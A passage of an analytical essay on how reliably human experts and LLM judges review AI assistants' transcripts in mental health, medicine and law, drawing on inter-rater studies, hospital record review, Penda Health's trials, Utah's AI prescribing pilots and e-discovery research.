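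Borgohain and Mariathas found that 82% of the variation in the yes-or-no verdicts remained unexplained after they accounted for the physician and the criterion. Some of this may be individual inconsistency. They cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had once diagnosed as atypical, a borderline category, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement between doctors would also appear if one doctor judged the same case again.

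Jafari and colleagues favour values as the explanation, but the HealthBench results limit how far it extends. If physicians had strong general outlooks, some should have been consistently stricter than others, but which physician gave the verdict explained only 2.4% of the variation. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the disagreement rate. Individual physicians did interpret particular criteria in their own way, which may account for a further 8% or so of the variation. Outlooks probably matter more when experts must decide what a chatbot should do, as on the boundaries scale, than when they apply criteria that already specify it.

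### What training can fix and what needs a decision

Training can teach raters to use a scale consistently, recognise when a criterion applies and distinguish a partial failure from a complete one, but it can't settle whether a therapy assistant should remind people in every conversation that it is an AI. The SAFE-Teen clinicians had a similar dispute over how far a chatbot should probe for risk, since asking can introduce worries the teenager didn't have. The K-Bench clinicians' disagreements over severity were mostly between neighbouring levels, particularly high and imminent risk, and a deployer may well set its threshold for calling emergency services between those two. How sure a reviewer must be before making that call depends on how the deployer weighs a death the call might have prevented against a frightening and unnecessary police visit.

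Someone with the authority to decide has to settle questions like these. Raters can then answer factual questions on the form. All three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study would probably give the same answer to "Did the chatbot say in its reply that it was an AI?", even if some of them thought the rule requiring it was pointless.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration or adjudication would help, because experts who talk until they agree may just be conforming. The VERA-MH form illustrates this risk. On the form, failing to ask directly about suicidal thoughts when there are signs of risk counts as potentially harmful, and that item accounted for 144 of the 270 ratings on its dimension. The alpha of 0.77 therefore partly measures how consistently six clinicians applied a judgment already built into the form. That judgment has good clinical support, but the clinicians'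 agreement adds no independent evidence for it.

Such conformity is often acceptable to a deployer, because users in similar danger should get similar treatment. It is less useful in an audit that looks for harms nobody has written a rule about. For such an audit, it makes more sense to follow Jafari and colleagues, who suggest asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start and keeping their ratings separate. C's 332 low scores would then appear as one policy question for the deployer rather than 332 faulty replies for engineers to fix.

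A deployer can often tell which kind of disagreement it has by asking the two raters to describe what the reply did. If they describe it differently, they need a clearer form or more of the transcript. If they describe it the same way but still give different scores, another training session is unlikely to help.

Jafari and colleagues also recommend treating disagreement as a sign that a case needs more attention. That requires a second reader, because software can't yet predict where experts will disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, their best model of this kind would rank the disputed one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

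How much experts agree can also depend on which model they are reviewing. Of the four models that Jafari and colleagues' panel rated, GPT-5 caused the most disagreement about boundaries and Grok-4 the most about empathy. The VERA-MH clinicians found long, many-sided replies harder to rate consistently during practice. A panel that agreed well before a model update may need testing again afterwards.

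### Choosing the right expert

Experts who share a narrow specialty can still disagree. Psychiatrists A and C, who disagreed most, had both trained in child and adolescent psychiatry. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about as often on cases in their own specialty as on others. This was a weak test, because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person usually received.

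The VERA-MH validation offers a hint that the type of training matters. A psychologist and two counsellors or family therapists rated every conversation. On 113 judgments, one rater disagreed with the other two. That rater was the psychologist only 7 times, compared with the 38 or so expected if each rater had been equally likely to dissent. Psychologists' longer training might explain this, but so might greater familiarity with the rating form, and only two psychologists took part.

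A more direct approach is to let raters say when a case is outside their competence. In Philipp and colleagues' study, physicians could mark an answer "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to judge it, and they did so more often on questions they found difficult. By contrast, seven of the nine LLM judges abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, and two of the strongest gave a definite verdict on every answer.

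Most review forms don't let raters abstain, so a family therapist who isn't sure what stopping lithium does must either guess or look it up. With an abstain button, she could pass the transcript to a psychiatrist or pharmacist. A psychiatrist who mainly prescribes drugs might pass the panic case to a therapist who treats anxiety. Abstention works only if raters recognise the limits of their knowledge, and the most confident rater may be the one who should have abstained. In a live queue, abstaining also has to send the transcript straight to someone else. An audit report should include the number of judgments raters declined, because leaving out the hard cases makes agreement look higher.

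### Does disagreement make experts useless?

The three psychiatrists mostly disagreed about how good an acceptable answer was. A review queue mainly exists to find unacceptable answers, so their disagreement is a weak reason for a deployer not to pay for expert review. Experts seem to agree better on facts and serious mistakes. Philipp and colleagues' physicians agreed fairly well on which answers were wrong. Krishnan and colleagues' psychiatrists never differed by more than one level of suicide risk, and Kumar and colleagues' experts never split over whether a reply was dismissive or validating, whereas crowdworkers often did. HealthBench physicians disagreed most about middling answers. This is partly arithmetic, since there is little room for disagreement on an answer that nearly every physician passes, but a weaker form of the pattern remained when Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for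 this.

Two psychiatrists might well disagree about whether to phone the woman who stopped her lithium or message her first, but both would very likely reject the reply that congratulated her for stopping.

The claim that experts agree on gross failures rests on indirect evidence, because none of these studies planted a set of plainly dangerous replies and counted how many each expert caught. The 63 VERA-MH disagreements between the best and worst ratings also count against the claim, unless the form's design explains most of them. A single expert's verdict on a borderline transcript is weak evidence, and a deployer should want a second opinion before taking an action it can't undo.

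The studies also don't show that an LLM judge could replace the experts, even if it agrees with them more than they agree with one another. On the main K-Bench items, the judge matched the clinicians' consensus 94.2% of the time, while pairs of clinicians matched each other 89.4% of the time. But a consensus is easier to match than another person's ratings. When the VERA-MH team treated its judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared their judge with individual clinicians, and it correlated with them slightly better than they did with one another (0.49 against 0.41). That may only mean that the judge is more consistent. A judge that follows a panel's form will also repeat the panel's policy choices and any mistake its members all share.

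## Medical assistants and the evidence from hospital record review

Hospitals have long searched their own records for harm. Most records contain nothing wrong, and physicians cost too much to read them all, so hospitals use two-stage record review. A nurse or trained screener first checks each record against a fixed list of warning signs. A physician then reads only the records with at least one warning sign and judges whether the care harmed the patient.

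Reviewing hospital records resembles reviewing an AI medical assistant's transcripts, and researchers have spent decades measuring how well people review records. Their findings are useful here, although none of the research involved AI conversations.

### The nurse's list and the physician's verdict

The Harvard Medical Practice Study, published in 1991, covered about 30,000 records from 51 hospitals in New York State. It became the model for later studies, which adapted its 18 screening criteria. *Direct medical costs of adverse events in Dutch hospitals* lists the version that 66 Dutch nurses used in 2005 and 2006. Most of its criteria are events, such as an unplanned readmission, a return to the operating room, a cardiac arrest or a bad reaction to a drug. Two concern complaints and possible lawsuits. The last is any other undesirable outcome, which lets a nurse forward a record that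 meets none of the other criteria.

According to *Design of a retrospective patient record study*, the Dutch nurses started with the nursing notes and turned to the doctors' notes if they found no criterion there. One criterion was enough to send the record to a physician. Physicians in these studies usually score, from 1 to 6, how likely it is that care, not the illness, caused the harm. The minimum score for an adverse event (harm caused by care) varies. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* compared six studies that used such a scale, and four required at least a 4 while two required only a 2.

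The Global Trigger Tool, from the US Institute for Healthcare Improvement, has 53 triggers. In *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, nurses applied the 18 criteria and the 53 triggers to the same records. A nurse who found a trigger also had to decide whether it pointed to possible harm, and physicians reviewed the record only if the nurse thought it did. This saves physicians' time but leaves a clinical judgment to the first reader.

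How much harm reviewers find depends heavily on the method. The two American studies behind the best-known estimates found adverse events in 2.9% to 3.7% of admissions, according to *How many deaths are due to medical error?* A later review, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, put the figure at 30% to 35%. Different definitions of harm probably explain much of the gap. The Harvard study counted only injuries that lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge, while the Global Trigger Tool also counts temporary harm, such as a rash that needed treatment. A deployer that publishes a harm rate for its medical assistant is just as free to choose what counts as harm.

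### What the first reader misses

If the nurse finds nothing, no physician opens the record. A trigger has to leave a trace in the record, and a missed diagnosis that nobody discovers during the stay doesn't leave one. The Global Trigger Tool also largely excludes harm from omissions, meaning care the patient should have received but didn't. That exclusion would be a serious problem in a review of AI transcripts, since the main fault in the reply to the lithium message was an omission.

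Triggers still find far more events than staff report. Voluntary reports pick up about 4% of the events that trigger review finds, according to the review cited in the Estonian study. Using 21 triggers, *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients* found drug reactions in about 29% of patients, while staff had reported them in 0.8%. The nearest chatbot equivalent of a voluntary report is a complaint or a thumbs-down. If users reported bad advice as rarely as hospital staff report harm, a deployer that relied on complaints would learn of about one case in 25. Users might report more readily than staff because they have no blame to fear, but they often can't tell that the advice was bad.

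### Whether a second physician helps

In the Dutch study, two physicians read each selected record independently, then discussed any disagreement until they agreed. *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve* (Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2009) reports a kappa of 0.64 between partners on whether an adverse event had occurred. A second pair repeated the process for 119 records, and kappa between the two pairs was only 0.25.

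The higher figure probably comes from partners' earlier discussions of many other records, not from discussing the record at hand, since they gave their first verdicts before talking about it. Two physicians who keep settling disagreements learn each other's standards and apply them to the next record, while another pair settles on different standards.

Suppose two pairs of physicians each read the same 100 records. Ten contain a plain injury, 20 contain an expected side effect such as nausea after chemotherapy, and the rest are clean. The first pair has come to count expected side effects as harm, and the second to ignore them. The physicians in each pair agree with each other on every record, so kappa within each pair is 1. The two pairs agree on only 80 records. They would agree on 66 by chance (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66), so kappa between the pairs is (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or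 about 0.41.

The real comparison rests on few records, so its 95% confidence interval is wide (0.05 to 0.45), but even the upper limit is well below 0.64. Zegers and colleagues conclude that two physicians with a consensus procedure are no more reliable than one. The result also casts some doubt on the 97% agreement in the Ash audit, because no second pair of psychologists reviewed those transcripts. A deployer could rotate partners and occasionally send the same transcripts to two pairs that have never worked together.

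Physicians find it harder still to say whether better care would have prevented a death. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine used the Harvard study to estimate that medical errors killed up to 98,000 hospital patients a year. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer examined such judgments in *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), for which 14 internists produced 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven Veterans Affairs hospitals. The internists judged about 6% of the deaths preventable. But when they were also asked about the patients' prospects, their answers implied that only about 0.5% of those who died would have lived another three months in good cognitive health with the best care. Reliability was 0.34 even with two reviewers per death.

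Hayward and Hofer found that many deaths had at least one reviewer who firmly believed different care would have saved the patient, while the typical reviewer of the same death saw no error, or one that made little difference. This matters for any queue that escalates a transcript when one reader objects. If five readers each wrongly object to 5% of sound replies, independently of one another, 23% of sound replies will draw at least one objection (1 − 0.95⁵).

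A reply in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation newsletter (APSF 2001) noted that the 6% was close to the Harvard study's 8%. It also suggested that many physicians resented the published death figures by 2001, so Hayward and Hofer's reviewers may have unconsciously wanted a lower number. Reviewers employed by a deployer could also want a lower number.

### Hindsight bias

A physician who reviews a hospital death already knows that the patient died. That knowledge can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision more harshly and to see its result as more predictable after learning that the result was bad.

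In an invented case, a man tells a medical assistant that his calf has hurt since a long flight two days ago, and the assistant suggests stretching and drinking plenty of water. In one version, he goes jogging that weekend. In the other, he dies of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs. The transcript is the same in both versions, and in both the assistant should have asked whether his leg was swollen and whether he was short of breath. A reviewer who knows he died will probably call the reply a gross failure, while one who knows he went jogging might consider it acceptable.

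Hospital reviews are especially prone to this bias because the screening criteria select patients for whom something went wrong. An investigation of a chatbot that begins with a death or a lawsuit has the same problem. As with the Tumbler Ridge account, a fairer review would hide the outcome and mix the transcript in with similar ones. Harsh verdicts in hindsight aren't always wrong, though, because a death can make a reviewer look harder and notice an unasked question that any competent clinician would have asked.

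### Applying the method to AI transcripts

A deployer could write its own criteria and have a generalist or an LLM judge look for them. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a review of studies covering more than 550,000 records, includes two that developed triggers for mental health care, so the approach can stretch beyond surgery and drugs. Some of the hospital criteria have plausible equivalents:

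| Hospital criterion | Possible sign in a transcript |
|---|---|
| Unplanned readmission | The user returns within days with the same symptom, now worse |
| Adverse drug reaction | The user describes a new symptom after following advice about a medicine |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | The user mentions an ambulance or an emergency department |
| Dissatisfaction with care | The user says that a doctor or pharmacist contradicted the assistant |
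| Any other undesirable outcome | The screener thinks something looks wrong |

All but the last of these signs depend on the user coming back to say what happened. Hospital staff keep writing until the patient goes home or dies, but the transcript of the man with the sore calf ends when he closes the app after being told to stretch. He may be fine, or he may have gone to hospital that night. The users whom bad advice harmed most may be the least likely to return, so a low count of these signs could mean either that the advice is safe or that the people it harmed didn't come back. Reviewers can still count unsound replies, but they would need to know the outcomes to count injuries.

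A transcript also contains less information than a hospital record, which includes temperatures, test results and notes from several people who may correct one another. The transcript has only what the user typed. The assistant didn't ask, so the man never mentioned that one calf was bigger than the other. An assistant that asks good questions will therefore have more warning signs in its transcripts than a careless one, whose conversations screeners won't select. A deployer comparing two assistants would do better to have clinicians read a random sample of transcripts from each than to count how often the transcripts trigger a criterion.

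### Physician ratings at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried something close to that with AI Consult, software that advises clinicians. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. The software checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can ignore its advice.

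Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits, comparing those to officers who had the tool with those to officers who didn't. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The panel had training calls, office hours and an agreed example for every point on the rating scale.

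Two physicians rated 1,387 of the visits, and they agreed poorly. Kappa was 0.22 on whether the treatment contained a meaningful error, and no higher than 0.29 on any of the four aspects of care. Rare errors, which sometimes produce a low kappa, can't explain the one for treatment, because the published effect sizes imply that the physicians found a treatment error in roughly half the visits. At that rate, two raters would agree about 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.22 means these two agreed about 61% of the time.

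The ratings were still good enough to compare the two groups. Treatment errors were 13% less common with the tool, and diagnostic errors were 16% less common. Random disagreement between raters averages out over thousands of visits if the raters are equally strict with both groups, which was likely here because they didn't know which group each visit belonged to. The same ratings would be weak evidence that a particular officer's prescription was wrong. A deployer can likewise use inconsistent reviewers to compare two versions of an assistant, but it needs much stronger evidence to establish what happened to a particular user.

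Because the sample was random, it also includes errors the software failed to flag. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the final treatment signal was red and in 34% of visits where it was green. If Penda had sent physicians only the red visits, they would have missed the errors in the green ones. Some of the 34% may be sound decisions that one rater disliked, given how often the raters disagreed.

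Penda could also ask patients how they were, which most chatbot deployers can't do. It phoned them eight days later, and 3.8% of those who had seen an officer with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

A later randomised trial followed patients more closely. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, analysed 9,347 patients and found that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment, the result slightly favoured the tool but was compatible with no effect. Experts who read the notes rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when officers had the tool. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since most patients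 recovered anyway. But it shows that expert ratings of the record can improve without a detectable gain for patients.

OpenAI, whose model powers the tool, funded the 2025 study and took part in its analysis. Both studies tested software that advises a clinician who has examined the patient, so they provide only indirect evidence about an assistant that talks to patients without a clinician.

### Physicians who check AI prescriptions in Utah

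Utah has gone further and lets some companies' AI systems prescribe, with physician review that loosens in stages. Doctronic charges $4 to renew a prescription from a list of about 190 medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Legion also handles renewals, under rules published by the Utah Department of Commerce. In Nolla Health's pilot, the AI issues new prescriptions for acne, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

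| Pilot | Physician checks before the prescription goes out | Physician checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 |
| Legion | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000, with over 99% agreement |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient |

After that, physicians check a weekly sample of Nolla's prescriptions and, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, a random sample of Doctronic's. Only the first stage reliably protects the patient receiving the prescription. A later check might catch a mistake before the patient has taken many tablets, but only if it happens quickly.

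Legion's first threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. An AI whose long-run agreement rate with physicians is 97% still has about a one in eight chance of passing, and one with a rate of 99% has about a one in nine chance of failing. A larger weakness is that agreement counts only the errors the physician notices, so a tired physician who approved everything would give the AI a perfect score.

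Doctronic's early results are hard to interpret. Nonalgorithmic, citing an investigation by the Utah radio station KUER, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September 2026. Both physician reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern in 13 of the renewals reviewed. The company has claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. That agreement rate would fall short of Legion's threshold, though the two companies may define agreement differently.

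The 13 cases leave out any renewal to which only one physician objected, and there could be many. If each physician objected to 5% of renewals and the two agreed no better than Penda's raters did on treatment, with a kappa of 0.22, both would object to about 1.3% of renewals and exactly one would object to about 7.4%, nearly six times as many. Hayward and Hofer's results suggest that a good share of those lone objections would be outlying opinions, but some would identify real errors that the other physician missed, and someone would have to adjudicate the objections to tell which are which.

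Utah's physicians also face the problem of thin records. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass a request to a physician if the case is complex or the information conflicts. But some of the medicines on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require regular blood tests. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public materials showing that the system has access to test results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. If a patient says she feels well but her last blood test shows a problem, software that has only her answers cannot detect the conflict.

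Utah has begun its own checks. Ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing Doctronic's figures, and the state brought in outside evaluators when it expanded the programme in October, as Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Nolla's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), lets the company give outside auditors records of individual patients only after removing the patients' identities. An auditor who doubted a prescription would have to go through the company to find out what happened to the patient.

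Hospitals also use small random samples. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, reviewed 20 records a month for four years, 960 in all. Samples of that size can track common problems but will include few rare ones. If one prescription in 200 were unsafe, a physician who checked 20 a week would see an unsafe one about every ten weeks, and might not recognise it.

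### Approving a fluent draft

Physicians increasingly check AI-drafted replies to patients' messages before editing or sending them. Say a patient writes that her new water tablets make her dizzy when she stands up, and that she has been taking ibuprofen for her knee. The draft tells her to stand up slowly, keep drinking fluids and call if she faints. It is warm, clear and correct, but it doesn't mention the ibuprofen, which can damage the kidneys when taken with water tablets.

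A doctor who checks the draft sentence by sentence will find nothing to correct. To notice the omission, she has to go back to the patient's message and work out what a good answer would contain, which is the effort the draft was supposed to save. Clear, well-organised writing makes the omission easier to miss, because when a colleague writes that way, it usually means they have thought about the case. After 50 sound drafts, a quick glance also seems like enough, and each uneventful approval strengthens the habit. This tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking is called automation bias.

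Medical experts in Cecil and Freedman's study found only 12% of the errors in chatbot answers. This shows that a medical qualification doesn't prevent such misses, though the experts weren't approving messages to their own patients.

Penda's clinical officers had the opposite problem. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed it fully in only 195 cases, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 716. The order of work may explain part of the contrast, because people tend to stay with whatever is already on the screen. An officer had already written down a plan when the alert appeared, so accepting the advice meant admitting a mistake and perhaps contradicting what the patient had just heard. A doctor who starts with a draft hasn't yet committed to an answer, and the easiest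 option is to send the draft as it is.

A clinic could use that tendency by having the doctor note the main points of her answer before she sees the draft, though this would take up some of the time the draft saves. It could also measure the problem by planting errors in a few drafts, counting how many of those drafts doctors approve, and blocking them from reaching patients. The same test would make Utah's agreement rates more informative, because if a physician catches nine out of ten planted errors, her approval of other prescriptions is some evidence that they are sound.

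## Legal assistants and the evidence from document review

In another invented case, a tenant loses an eviction hearing and asks a legal assistant that evening how long he has to appeal. It tells him 30 days and cites a real court rule, which sets that deadline for most civil judgments in his state. But eviction appeals there come under a different rule, which allows five days. He waits for his next pay cheque before filing, and by then he has lost the right to appeal.

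Nothing in this exchange would trigger a classifier, and the tenant won't complain about an answer he has no reason to doubt. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users, observes that users have to judge AI legal advice for themselves and often lack the expertise to do it. To catch the error, a deployer would have to sample unflagged conversations or flag every reply that mentions a time limit.

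### What a generalist can look up

A generalist with a table of the state's appeal deadlines could find the mistake in a minute. A generalist who checked only the citation would approve the reply, because the rule exists and sets the limit the assistant gave. A lawyer would also ask whether the five days run from the hearing or from the written judgment, whether the weekend counts, and whether the tenant must pay rent into court to stay in the flat during an appeal. She would check whether the tenant has any grounds to appeal, since he might do better to negotiate a later moving date.

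Other errors in legal transcripts divide in a similar way:

| Error | What a generalist can check | What needs legal judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | Whether the case or statute exists | Whether a real case supports the claim |
| Wrong jurisdiction | Whether the cited law comes from the user's state | Which law governs a dispute that crosses a border |
| Wrong deadline | The published limit for that type of case | When the clock started and whether anything pauses it |
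| Advice reserved for lawyers | Whether the reply breaks the deployer's written rule | Whether a court would call it practising law |
| Poor strategy | Very little | Whether the user is asking the right question |

Invented authorities get the most attention. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public database listed 2,199 cases of AI hallucination by October 2026. Invented authorities are also the easiest errors to check, and software can look up most citations without a person. Generalists can sometimes spot jurisdiction errors too. When Escher and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counts as a resignation, its answer began by assuming that the user lived in California. A generalist who could see that the account belonged to someone in Ohio would know to escalate that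 transcript.

### Advice that only a lawyer may give

US states generally let anyone explain the law, but they treat applying it to a particular person's situation without a law licence as the unauthorised practice of law. Explaining how eviction appeals work would be legal information, but telling a tenant to file by Saturday and drafting his notice would probably be legal advice, even if it were all correct.

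Courts have not settled whether a chatbot can break this rule. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in March 2026, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person. The answer may vary by state. In 1999 a federal court ruled that a program for writing wills and similar documents had practised law, and Texas then changed its statute to exempt software that carries a disclaimer.

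Escher and colleagues turned 65 court decisions about non-lawyers into test conversations, each with a short account of the user's problem and three requests. They took the rules for marking the replies in each conversation from the same decision. For an Ohio couple facing foreclosure, a reply could describe the process and the usual options, but naming the document they should file, or suggesting any wording for it, counted as advice. The team ran the conversations on 23 models, and an LLM judge classified 58.4% of the 26,910 replies as advice that only a lawyer may give.

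Someone without a law licence can probably apply rules like these. Two of the researchers, one with a law degree and one who had finished a year of law school, independently labelled 102 replies and reached a kappa of 0.78. But they had written the rules, so a generalist who was new to them might do worse. The LLM judge's kappa was 0.62 with one researcher and 0.59 with the other.

The label is of little use for ordering a review queue because it would flag more than half of the replies in this test and doesn't separate good advice from bad. The decision whether an assistant should give legal advice at all belongs to the deployer and the model provider. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its models favoured replies that avoid giving the impression of specific legal advice, and the 2026 version dropped that line. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave advice 35.6 percentage points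 more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5, though the two models differ in other ways.

### What four attorneys noticed

Escher and colleagues also paid four attorneys to read ten transcripts each in their own fields. The attorneys mostly complained about questions the models hadn't asked. After a car accident, the models did not ask about neurological injuries, which an injury lawyer would know to ask about because clients tend to talk about broken bones instead. When homeowners asked how to stop a sheriff's sale of their house, the models suggested options such as bankruptcy. The foreclosure attorney would have started with the family's finances, because a delay helps only if the family can use the time, for instance to sell the house themselves at a better price.

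Some of the advice could have backfired. One model drafted a demand that threatened to report the other side to the state's insurance regulator, which the attorney warned might count as extortion. Another asked an immigrant about arrests and visa violations, even though the conversation lacked the confidentiality of one with a lawyer. A generalist checking each sentence against a statute book would have missed nearly all of these problems, just as a doctor can approve a draft that is accurate but omits the ibuprofen.

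A review by four attorneys can show what kinds of fault lawyers see, but not how common those faults are. The attorneys could see the researchers' labels as they read, and no lay readers reviewed the same transcripts. Lawyers also have a commercial interest in the boundary around legal practice. Escher and colleagues want the profession to enforce that boundary, but acknowledge that lawyers have made more complaints about unauthorised practice than consumers have.

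### How consistently lawyers review documents

The largest body of evidence on legal reviewers comes from lawsuits. In the United States, each side must hand over the documents that the other side properly requests, so companies pay teams of lawyers to read emails and mark each one as relevant or not. Because this is expensive, researchers have tested how well the lawyers do it.

Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, studied a review that Verizon carried out for the US Justice Department when buying the phone company MCI. In that review, 225 attorneys worked through 1.6 million documents in four months, at about $8.50 a document. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers independently read the same random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the original decisions. Oot, a senior Verizon litigator, then decided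 the 1,487 documents on which the teams disagreed.

| | Marked relevant | Agreed with the original review | Found, of the 488 originally marked relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 24% | 76% | 49% |
| Team B | 29% | 72% | 54% |
| After Oot's decisions | 19% | 80% | 44% |

The two teams agreed on 70% of the documents, with a kappa of 0.24. Raw agreement overstates the reviewers' reliability here, as it does with mostly safe transcripts, since rejecting all 5,000 documents unread would have matched the original review 90% of the time. Adjudication raised agreement with the original review, but mainly by rejecting more documents. It identified fewer of the 488 documents the original review had marked relevant than either team had alone.

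Some of the disagreement reflects different thresholds for relevance. The new teams marked more than twice as many documents as relevant as the original attorneys did, which suggests they defined relevance more broadly. Roitblat and colleagues also blame fatigue, since the original review ran 16 hours a day, seven days a week.

Nobody can say which team was right without an agreed answer key. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, calculated Team A's precision as 20% if the original review was correct and 61% if the adjudicated decisions were. The higher figure overstates the team's precision, because the adjudicated key treats every document on which the two teams agreed as correctly marked. A deployer that asks one lawyer to settle disputes between two others would produce the same kind of key.

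### What reviewers missed in the Enron emails

Grossman and Cormack had a better answer key for their own comparison. It came from a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which research teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the bankrupt energy company Enron for documents relevant to mock legal requests. Law students or lawyers from document-review companies marked a sample of the documents for each request. The teams could appeal any marking to a senior lawyer, whose decision was final.

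Two of the teams used what lawyers call technology-assisted review. At the University of Waterloo, people searched for likely documents and marked them as relevant or not, and software learned from these decisions to rank the rest. People then read down the ranking, and their new decisions updated it. Across five requests, the two teams found 77% of the relevant documents on average, with a precision (the share of selected documents that were relevant) of 85%, and their staff read about 2% of the collection. If the students and lawyers had read everything, they would have found an estimated 59%, with a precision of 32%. The difference in precision is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in the share found could be.

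The human reviewers' results varied enormously with the request:

| Request | Reviewers | Relevant documents found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" commodity deals | Law students | 76% | 5% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | Law students | 80% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | Professional reviewers | 25% | 13% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | Professional reviewers | 37% | 26% |
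| Fantasy football and gambling | Professional reviewers | 79% | 89% |

The students and professionals worked on different requests, so the table is no basis for ranking them. The professionals' figures alone ranged from 25% to 79%. A deployer that tested its reviewers on simple consumer questions would learn little about how they handle immigration questions.

To find out why the professional reviewers missed relevant documents, Grossman and Cormack read 211 that the reviewers had rejected but a technology-assisted team and the senior lawyer had judged relevant. They classed 137 as plain mistakes, such as passing over an email in which someone at Enron planned to be "shredding" until 11am. In another 67, the reviewer had not followed the senior lawyer's definition, which counted even automatic warnings about full mailboxes as relevant to document destruction. They considered only the remaining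 seven debatable.

If that pattern holds for chatbot transcripts, many misses by legal reviewers would come from inattention, and more legal training wouldn't prevent them. The count has weaknesses, though. Grossman and Cormack judged the errors themselves, and Cormack had taken part in Waterloo's entry. They also picked these two teams out of eleven because they expected them to do well. The 211 couldn't include any document that both people and software missed.

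Keyword flags can miss relevant conversations because people describe the same thing in different words. Roitblat and colleagues describe a 1985 study of a lawsuit over a train that failed to stop, in which searchers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found about 20%. Some writers had called the crash an "accident" or a "disaster", while others called it "the unfortunate incident". A keyword flag for "eviction" could likewise miss a tenant who writes that the judge "wants us out".

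### Whether legal training helps

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three groups of people who judged search results: experts who had written the search topics, experts in the same kind of task who had not written them, and non-experts who had not written them either. The groups agreed poorly with one another, and the choice of group changed search systems' scores slightly but consistently. The paper has two published abstracts with different conclusions about the non-experts. According to the version on Microsoft's website, non-experts may not be able to replace the experts, but according to the version that NIST lists under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), they may be able to, with some caution. In both versions, the people who wrote the topics are the preferred judges.

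No one who reviews a legal assistant's transcripts has quite that advantage, because someone else asked the question. Even a housing lawyer has to guess what a tenant needed.

Legal training seems to matter little for plain document review. In Wang's *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery*, four law students and four library-science students judged documents under the same guidelines and were equally accurate on relevant ones. *A user study of relevance judgments for E-discovery* (2010) reports that the library students were slightly less accurate on irrelevant documents and that both groups worked at about the same speed. In an even smaller comparison by the information scientist William Webber, described by the trade blog eDiscovery Daily, trained reviewers did no better than two high-school students.

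Experience within the profession may not add much either. In Roegiest and McNulty's *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, nine lawyers searched 50 contracts for five kinds of clause. They mostly agreed on where the relevant passages were but not on where each began and ended, and those with more experience of such work did not stand out. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) compared seven groups of legal reviewers and could not identify one that was clearly best.

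### Limits of the comparison

Judging whether a document is relevant is easier than judging whether advice is sound. A reviewer can tell whether an email mentions shredding by reading it, but judging whether bankruptcy suits a family requires facts that may not be in the transcript. Other students matched law students at finding what was in the documents, but this is little evidence of whether they would notice that an AI had failed to ask a necessary question.

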